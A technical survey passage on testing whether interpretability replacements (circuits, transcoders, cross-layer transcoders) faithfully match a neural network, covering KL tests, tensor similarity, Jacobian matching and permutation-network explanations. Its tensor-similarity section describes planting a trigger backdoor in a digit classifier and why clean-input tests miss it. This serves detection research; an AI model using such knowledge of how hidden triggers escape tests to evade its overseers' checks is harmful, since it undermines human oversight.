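To disable the components outside a circuit, researchers ran the model on a second text and replaced those components' outputs with their outputs from that run. They did this for a million pairs of texts and compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's. The original studies used closely matched texts. In the recipient task, for example, the two texts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. The table shows KL divergences for matched texts and for texts paired at random.

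| Circuit | Mean, matched | Largest, matched | Mean, random pairs | Largest, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the full model were certain of a word and the circuit gave that word a probability of 0.015%, the divergence would be 8.83. In one matched case, Stephen and Jacob are together and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit strongly prefers "Jacob". Such failures are uncommon, since 99% of the matched pairs for this circuit had a divergence of at most 2.49. The year circuit did much better. Its most likely answers were all valid years even in its ten worst matched cases.

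The choice of the second text matters as much as the choice of the first. Pairing texts at random raised the recipient circuit's mean divergence almost ninefold. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object. The result is good evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but weaker evidence against a circuit claimed only to work with matched texts.

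With random pairs, the recipient circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They haven't found a mechanism, and a basketball also appears in several of the worst cases. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do worse on others.

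They took the worst cases from a random sample and did not optimise the inputs, so a directed search could find larger errors.

#### Directed searches and their limits

A common directed search starts from an ordinary input, calculates which small change would increase the error most, makes that change and repeats. This search can't find a silent unit if it starts where the unit is off. Suppose the replacement equals the original plus ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 50). For any input vector of length less than 10, the extra term is zero and stays zero after a small enough change, so the search finds no change that increases the error.

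A tester who can read the weights doesn't have this problem. Among inputs of the same length, the one in the direction of the weights (3, 4) activates the unit most, and the input (9, 12), which lies in that direction, makes the extra term 25. The tester can construct an input this way for every feature of a transcoder, then check whether any real text produces a similar vector.

Any search for inputs on which two components differ needs limits on the permitted inputs. Without limits, f(x) = x and g(x) = 1.01x can differ by any amount, because x can be any size. For a language model, searching real or plausible texts is more informative than searching arbitrary vectors.

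Formal verification can check a whole region of inputs instead of individual points. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in small image classifiers by removing parts one at a time, as long as the outputs stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's. In one version of the method they checked this on sampled images, and in another they proved it for every image within a small distance of the samples.

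Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling version, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance everywhere in the same regions. The verified circuits all did, as their method guarantees. They were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. A circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance at even one point, so the percentages don't measure how large or common the disagreements are.

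A finite number of black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cannot rule out every difference between two functions unless the tester already knows something about them.

### Gaussian inputs and tensor similarity

Synthetic inputs such as Gaussian noise cover directions that natural data leaves out. For some networks, the average over all Gaussian inputs can be calculated from the weights, without running the network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this calculation in a score called tensor similarity.

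The networks have to be polynomials. A bilinear layer, for example, multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, whereas an ordinary MLP applies ReLU to one. If the sums are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, the layer computes the polynomial x₁² + x₁x₂.

Take this as the replacement g, and let the original be f(x) = x₁². The score is a cosine between functions, with the average product of their outputs in the role of the dot product:

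similarity = E[fg] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

Here E is the average over independent standard Gaussian inputs. The calculation has three steps.

1. Multiply out the products. This gives fg = x₁⁴ + x₁³x₂, f² = x₁⁴ and g² = x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂².
2. Replace each term with its known Gaussian average. The average of x₁⁴ is 3, the average of x₁²x₂² is 1, and any term with an odd power averages 0. The three products therefore average 3, 3 and 4.
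3. Divide. The similarity is 3/√(3·4) ≈ 0.87.

If x₂ is always 0 in the natural data, f and g give the same output on every natural input, so a test on that data would find no difference. The term x₁x₂ acts like a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger, here a non-zero x₂.

The score depends on the polynomial and not on how the weights produce it, so weight symmetries such as reordering neurons don't affect the score. A deep network's polynomial has too many terms to write out, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead work through the layers in order and carry forward only a matrix of average products. In a post about the paper, they describe this efficient calculation as a very tight approximation.

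This approach fails for most networks with ReLU, whose outputs aren't polynomials. A single layer of ReLU neurons without biases is an exception. If two such neurons have weight vectors w and v at an angle θ (in radians), the average product of their outputs is ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π). The formula doesn't apply to a second layer, because the inputs to that layer aren't Gaussian.

#### The planted trigger

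Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on a one-layer bilinear network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. After normal training, they trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set.

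They saved versions of the network before and after the backdoor and compared every pair. The shift score is the average similarity within the "before" and "after" groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means the two groups are more distinct.

| What they compared | Shift score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
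| Raw weights, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Tests on clean images almost completely miss the change. Images with the trigger show it best, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't make them. Tensor similarity needs no images, and its score is clearly higher than the score from comparing outputs on clean images.

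Its lead over raw weights is smaller, and the post says raw weights aren't a bad baseline here. All the versions come from one training run, so their neurons stay in roughly the same order. The score of 0.43 depends on knowing which digit to examine. To find the digit, the post suggests first tracing the change to particular outputs. This would mostly point to 9, although the output for 4 also changed.

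A shift score of 0.24 shows that the network's function changed, but further training on harmless data can change it too. The test also requires a version of the network from before the backdoor was added.

Three other experiments used the score to follow training:

- **Forgetting.** A network learned the digits 0 to 8, then 9, and then trained without 9. The tensor similarity for the output 9 grouped the last stage with the stages before the network had learned 9. Similarity of outputs and of raw weights showed this much less clearly.
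- **Modular addition.** A network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113 continued to reorganise after its accuracy on new examples had become perfect.
- **Language.** For a small two-layer transformer with no MLPs, tensor similarity divided training into distinct periods, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues didn't investigate what changed between the periods, so the divisions could be unimportant.

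#### Does tensor similarity settle the question?

For a one-layer polynomial network, a similarity of exactly 1 proves that two functions are equal on every input, up to a positive factor. But a trained replacement will almost never score exactly 1. Most networks also aren't polynomials, so the method excludes standard transformers and can't compare an ordinary MLP with a ReLU transcoder. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones, but this doesn't help someone who needs to study an existing standard transformer.

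The positive factor is easier to deal with. Tensor similarity ignores size, as an ordinary cosine does, but the same calculation also gives the sizes of the two functions, so reporting their ratio beside the similarity removes the ambiguity. In the example, g is √(4/3) ≈ 1.15 times as large as f, and the identity from the first section gives a normalised MSE of 1/3 under Gaussian inputs.

More seriously, a tensor similarity below 1 is an average over noise that the model never receives. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much this matters with tiny networks that find the second-largest of four numbers. Tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs on eight of nine input distributions. On the ninth, where one of the four numbers was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. That case may be the most relevant to language models, since some of their hidden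 vectors also have a few large, nearly constant coordinates. Even a high correlation shows only that the two scores rise and fall together, not that they are equal.

The house-number network may also have been an easy case. A degree-2 polynomial can't confine a backdoor to a small region of input space, so the backdoor also affects the network's outputs on many other inputs, including noise. A deep ReLU network can confine a difference to a tiny region, where it would barely affect an average over Gaussian inputs.

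A commenter on the post objected that in a language model, differences on random strings would dominate the score. A co-author replied that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that the score could replace the standard Gaussian with one that has the covariance of a chosen dataset, so that its coordinates vary as much as the data's and in the same combinations. The table shows both versions applied to two replacements for f(x) = x₁². In both cases, the average of x₁² in the data is 1.

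| Replacement | x₂ in the data | Similarity, standard Gaussian | Similarity, matched to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₁x₂ | Always 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| x₁² + 0.1x₂² | Average square of 100 | 0.996 | 0.42 |

With the standard Gaussian, x₁² + 0.1x₂² looks almost identical to the original, even though an input of (1, 10) gives 11 instead of 1. A Gaussian matched to the data exposes this error but hides the backdoor term x₁x₂, because it never varies x₂ either. Detecting both kinds of difference requires computing the score under both Gaussians.

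## Equal outputs from different computations

Premise 7 is that if two components give the same outputs on every input a claim covers, they also compute those outputs by the same steps. A replacement that uses the same steps as the original is mechanistically faithful (claim 6 on the earlier list). Zero output error on every input can't establish mechanistic faithfulness, because different procedures can give the same outputs.

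Selection sort and insertion sort return the same sorted list but compute it differently. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and inserts it into the part already sorted.

| List to sort | Selection sort after one step | Insertion sort after one step | Both at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |
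| (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |

Comparing the final lists never reveals a difference. Comparing the intermediate lists does, but only for some inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers introduced this problem, largely without noticing, when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a vector contains, and its features can be valid even if they make the model's later steps hard to explain. Because a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, its description can be wrong even when its output matches the layer's.

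Two computations can differ less if their results have to match at every step. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after each step would probably be the same program. A single-layer transcoder is similarly constrained, because it has to reproduce that layer's output with one layer of features. Olah's toy model shows that the transcoder's computation can still differ from the original layer's.

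### A transcoder that memorises one input

The original in Olah's model computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two ReLU units:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the original's units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0). The transcoder developed an extra feature that activates on p and outputs p:

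y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The features for the first three coordinates also stopped activating on p. The original treats p like any other input, so the extra feature describes something the original doesn't do.

A simplified version with three coordinates shows why training leads to this result. No coordinate is negative, so the original returns its input unchanged. Suppose 5% of training inputs are (1, 1, 1) and the rest have a single non-zero coordinate between 0 and 1. The replacement has one feature for each coordinate, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for the first, and a memorising feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that adds to all three outputs.

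| Input | Original output | Replacement output | Active units, original | Active features, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), never in training | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The replacement has an MSE of zero on the training distribution. A faithful copy would also have an MSE of zero, but it would average 1.1 active features per input, compared with 1.0 for the replacement. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the replacement, even though it fails completely on (1, 1, 0).

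Olah found that a transcoder forms memorising features only when the data contain repeats and the training penalises active features. The product of the two factors determined how much the transcoder memorised. Language models very likely memorise some texts themselves, and a faithful transcoder should then have a feature for each of them, so a memorising feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

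### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The simplified replacement matches the original at (1, 1, 1) but responds differently to small changes there. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the replacement. The original's Jacobian at that point is the identity matrix, and the replacement's is a matrix of ones. The two matrices differ by 1 in six entries, so the sum of squared differences is 6.

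Olah proposes adding this sum to the training loss, which he calls Jacobian matching:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

For an MLP in GPT-2 small, each Jacobian has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and calculating it for every token would take a great deal of computation. Training can instead penalise ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² for a random vector v, which takes little extra computation. If the coordinates of v are independent, with mean 0 and mean square 1, the average of this penalty over v equals the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. This average is the earlier formula for the error of a linear map, with Σ as the identity matrix.

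In the example, let each coordinate of v be 1 or −1 at random. The difference between the two results is (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂). The squared length of this difference is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, and 4 in the other 6. The average is (2·12 + 6·4)/8 = 6, as expected.

Jacobians are natural to compare because weight symmetries don't affect them. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons, and each neuron contributes its output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and if a neuron's input weights double while its output weights halve, its contribution doesn't change. The Jacobian at each input also shows which neurons are active together.

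Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature from Olah's transcoder, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

A perfect Jacobian match is evidence that two components compute the same function, but not direct evidence that they use the same steps. Two functions that agree throughout a region also have the same derivatives inside it, so ReLU(x) and (x + abs(x))/2 would pass. The Jacobian penalty helps because it tests behavior near each training point, which exposes features fitted to that point alone. For a single ReLU layer, a match also narrows down the possible steps considerably, since reordering and rescaling are almost always the layer's only weight symmetries. It narrows them down less for a replacement that spans several layers.

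Olah also describes two limits:

- **Gradient masking.** A transcoder can fake the right derivatives with features that barely activate. At x = 1, the feature ReLU(10x − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 but a derivative of 10, so a penalty on the size of activations hardly registers it. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to counting active features helps significantly.
- **Superposition.** Models appear to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to respond strongly in one direction, for that feature, and weakly in nine others, for the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that reproduced the nine weak responses would be copying a side effect, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

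Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The experiments cover only the toy problem, so they show that Jacobian matching can work but leave open whether it works on language models.

### A two-step calculation rebuilt in one

A cross-layer transcoder can depart from the original computation in more ways than a single-layer transcoder can, because its features can write directly to a later layer's output without using anything the layers in between computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network with hand-set weights, so its steps are known.

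The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when two inputs differ. The first layer checks the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and if they are equal, both e and f are 0. The values of g and h depend on c and d in the same way, so i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d. For example, if a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

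The network has only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers trained a CLT on all of them. The CLT reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal.

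One ReLU can recognise a single input. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. A sum of four such units gives i in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but the one for the second layer used e, f, g and h, as the original does.

The CLT matches the original on all 16 inputs, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we set e, f, g and h to 0 just before the second layer uses them, the original's answer is always ReLU(−1) = 0. The CLT computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d, so it predicts that the change will make no difference. The researchers confirmed that cutting this link between the layers breaks the original network.

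#### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

The cause lies in how the training loss counts features. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature adds this amount to the sparsity penalty, up to a constant factor:

tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

Here a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and W is all the vectors the feature writes to different layers, joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, not N. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the extra layers add even less to the penalty. The table compares the penalties when c·a = 1.

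| Layers written to | One feature for all layers | One feature per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 12.2 |

In CLTs that only limit the number of active features, writing to more layers incurs no penalty. The loss has no term for whether a later layer depends on an intermediate result, so training favors predicting the later output directly when the CLT can do so.

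The discount serves Ameisen and colleagues' goal of counting a feature that persists through many layers only once, which makes circuits easier to read. In graphs of how the model reaches a prediction, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, all of which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in a loop, which the CLT's graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model contains the same loop.

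#### Indirect evidence from language models

Nobody knows the steps a language model actually takes, so the evidence that CLTs skip some of them is indirect. The 2026 study trained a CLT and separate transcoders on GPT-2 small under otherwise matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from its first two layers, while all layers contributed about equally with separate transcoders.

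A CLT that skips steps would produce this pattern, but so could a faithful one. If many features appear early and persist, a CLT should represent each one once, in an early layer. The researchers suggest penalising the vector for each layer separately, which would remove the discount, but they hadn't tested this. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That informal result is slight evidence against the discount being the main cause.

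Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". With separate transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to produce this word, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

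The suppression experiment acts on the original model, so it shows that this direction can affect the choice of verb form, but not that the model normally arrives at "sell" this way. The researchers accept that the model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step would be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

### Do the steps matter if the outputs agree?

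A commenter on the study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1. Such inputs can distinguish the original from the one-step version built from four ReLUs. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1 and d = 1, the original has e = 2 and therefore i = 1, although c and d are equal, while all four one-step units output 0. The same kind of off-distribution test exposed simplified models earlier.

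One of the researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct outputs on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how the first works would be wrong for the second. On this view, perfect reconstruction isn't enough, because a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

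Which view is right depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants only to predict a model's outputs can use any replacement that gives the right outputs on every relevant input. The steps matter to someone who plans to edit the model or wants to know whether it calculates or recalls an answer. Setting e, f, g and h to zero changes the original's answer but not the one-step version's, and no choice of a, b, c and d can replace that test. However, an intervention puts a network into a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. If predictions about such states count, the commenter's standard also rules out most unfaithful replacements, and the two views are closer than they seem.

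### Perturbing a model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use interventions to check their CLTs. When they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the top token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add each layer's error back in, as *DifFRACT* does, and keep the attention patterns fixed. These corrections make the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt, so here too the match is no evidence of faithfulness.

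In one of their tests, Ameisen and colleagues switch off a feature in the original model and measure how much other features change. Across 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between the influence predicted by the replacement model and the measured effect was 0.72. They caution that part of this agreement is nearly automatic. If feature A directly affects B, and B affects C, the effect of A on B follows almost entirely from fixed weights, so the informative part is whether C changes as predicted.

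A second test is to make the same change to the original and the corrected replacement at one token, then compare how their internal vectors change in later layers. For small changes, this compares Jacobians, as Jacobian matching does. The simplified transcoder from Olah's problem would do badly on this test. At (1, 1, 1), where its output error is zero, raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the original's output by (0.1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.58 and a normalised MSE, without mean subtraction, of 2.

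For the CLTs, the cosine of about 0.8 and normalised MSE of about 0.4 mentioned earlier apply one layer after the change. The differences compound from layer to layer. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its length can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the corrected replacement doesn't recalculate its normalisation factors after the change.

Larger CLTs matched the original model's top token more often but responded slightly less faithfully to changes. Separate transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The separate transcoders had lower normalised MSE one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors grew somewhat faster over several layers.

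These results give no sign that CLTs are much less faithful than separate transcoders overall, though the averages could hide a few skipped steps that matter a lot for a particular explanation. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, rather than just to zero, to change the model's answer. They take this as a sign that their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

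### Three explanations of the same small networks

Researchers have also disagreed about how a network works even when they could test it on every possible input. The network in question has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and its task is to combine two permutations of five objects. A permutation is a way of rearranging the objects, and there are 120 of them, which together form the group S₅. Given two permutations, a and b, the network has to name the single permutation, ab, that has the same effect as b followed by a. There are only 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

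#### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A permutation can be written as a matrix that has a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation moves object j to position i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two such matrices combines the permutations. The trace of the matrix counts the objects that stay in place, so it is largest for the permutation that moves nothing. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c, and takes the trace, which is largest when c = ab. The network they studied in detail used a 4 × 4 version of these matrices and the sign, a single number that records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps.

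Their evidence included outputs, internal vectors and interventions:

- The traces of the 4 × 4 matrices and the signs together explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits.
- The 4 × 4 matrix for ab could be recovered from the hidden neurons with an MSE below 10⁻⁸.
- Removing the part of the hidden activity that carried this matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Replacing the neurons with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

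#### Checking where each object goes

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. On their account, each neuron helps to check one fact, such as whether ab moves object 1 to position 5. Suppose b moves object 1 to position k, and a moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Then ab moves object 1 to position 5 exactly when k = m. The neuron assigns the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five possibilities for k, and 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the corresponding possibilities for m. The two values add up to zero only if k = m.

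If k = 4 and m = 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron activates, which rules out position 5. If k = 2 and m = 4, the sum is −4 and ReLU sets it to 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect that case. Twenty-five facts of this kind identify the permutation. The sets of permutations that share such a fact are examples of cosets, which gave the explanation its name. Some neurons use less obvious kinds of cosets.

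Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of neurons in 228 networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. They also changed the networks in ways that should or shouldn't matter if the explanation was correct. The table gives averages over 128 networks trained on S₅.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the stored vectors for the left and right inputs | 1% |
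| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a much lower loss |

The last result fits the explanation well, because an absolute value would let a single neuron catch both kinds of mismatch.

They argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits their account, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose ab moves objects 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1, and a candidate c moves them to positions 2, 1 and 3. The two permutations agree only on object 1. Multiplying the matrix for ab by the inverse of the matrix for c gives a matrix with a trace of 1, because the trace counts the objects that both permutations move to the same position. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching positions can therefore produce identical logits.

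The tiny MSE of the recovered matrix shows that the hidden neurons contain the information in the matrix for ab, but it doesn't show how they obtained it either. Each entry of a permutation matrix is 1 or 0 depending on whether a particular object goes to a particular position, which is what Stander's neurons detect. A researcher could therefore recover the matrix with almost no error from a network that computed these facts without multiplying the matrices for a and b.

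#### What separated the explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier papers had described real properties of individual neurons but had not explained exactly how the neurons work together. In their account, the network stores a small set of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges the vectors within that set. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's weights are combinations of matrix entries and are constant on cosets, they must have this form.

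The new account explained why networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. For the less common kind, the smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common kind.

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, ideally in less time than trying every input would take. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the idealised network's correct logit exceeds the others, and how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct logit leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't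 count that input as correct.

| Method, averaged over 100 networks | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average was 50.4% because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks where it failed did depart from the explanation, for example because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without a known departure, the average was 91.7%. All the networks had the neuron properties described in the two earlier papers, so checking for those properties couldn't have distinguished the two groups.

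Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation couldn't be true. The effects were in the same direction as in Stander's experiments. Such results are therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although different results could have refuted it.

A guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation leaves many details open, and the program must assume the worst about each. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, even though it is formally about outputs. The program needs only a third of the time because it checks the idealised network on a single input and relies on symmetry for the other inputs. This works only if the real network nearly has the structure that the explanation describes.

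### When two interpretations count as equivalent

The explanations of the permutation networks overlap, which raises the question of when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two models without requiring an interpretation of either.

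The test creates variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a model's hidden vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where distance means the error left after the best linear map. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time. The score is

1 − |q₁ + q₂ − 1|

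where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of trials in which each model is closer to its own variant. Shares of 52% and 50% give a score of 0.98, and shares of 98% and 96% give 0.06.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers built to follow known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each algorithm had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01.

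They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the recipient task from the earlier circuit tests. Previous studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These scores agree with the previous studies, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could also make their hidden vectors alike. The artificial networks are stronger evidence because variants of the same algorithm had different architectures.

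The method depends on knowing which parts of a model can change without affecting the task. If a researcher gets the circuit wrong, the variants may not share the model's interpretation. The method also relies on similarity between vectors, and Sun and Toneva prove limits on what can be inferred from such similarity. Their upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is larger when the implementations of each can differ more. A vague interpretation such as "it sorts the list" covers very different networks, so similar hidden vectors are weak evidence that two models share it exactly.

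Whether two components take the same steps therefore depends on how detailed the description of the steps is. The four sorting networks take the same steps if the description is "sort the numbers, then check them", but not if it includes the order in which each network sorts.

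## How to report a fidelity claim

A researcher has trained a transcoder to replace the MLP in layer 6 of a 12-layer language model, and wants to use it to study how the model processes English web text. The researcher might write, "The replacement has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, so it is equivalent." Nobody can check this claim without knowing what the researcher means by "equivalent" and how they calculated 0.98. This section rewrites the claim so that a reader can check it. The example and all its numbers are fictional.

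### From one number to a checkable claim

"Equivalent" could mean any of the six claims defined earlier. This researcher needs the transcoder's output to be close to the MLP's on nearly all tokens of web text, which is (ε, δ)-equivalence. They also need the model's predictions to change little on average. The report should make clear that they don't need the outputs to match on every possible vector.

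The next detail to report is where in the network the vectors came from. If the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder are each 0.3 times as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.98 measured after adding them to the stream means a cosine of only 0.76 between the outputs. In this example, the researcher measured the 0.98 on the outputs.

The report also has to give the number and source of the test inputs. Here the researcher took 2,000 web documents that the transcoder was not trained on and picked one random token from each to keep the inputs close to independent.

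A report of normalised MSE has to specify the formula as well as the data, including whether the average output is subtracted before normalising. For example, when an MLP's output typically has length 10 and the error has length 2, the normalised MSE is 2²/10² = 0.04. If the average output accounts for 80% of the squared length, subtracting it first reduces the denominator to 20 and raises the normalised MSE to 0.20.

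Scores are easier to interpret alongside those of trivial baselines. Always outputting the average vector gives a cosine of 0.89, and the best linear map gives a cosine of 0.96 and a normalised MSE of 0.08. Reporting that the transcoder halves the linear map's error is more informative than reporting its cosine of 0.98, although it sounds less impressive.

A report that gives an average should also give a measure of spread and the worst cases. Before the test, the researcher defined a failure as an error longer than 5. Twelve of the 2,000 tokens failed. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply here, but the same binomial reasoning gives a 95% upper limit of 0.97% on the failure rate. The largest error has length 14, longer than the typical output, so the researcher should list the tokens with the largest errors.

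Cosine similarity and mean squared error don't measure how the error affects the model's predictions. When the researcher substitutes the transcoder at every token position, the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.012, compared with 0.05 for the linear map and 0.20 for the average vector.

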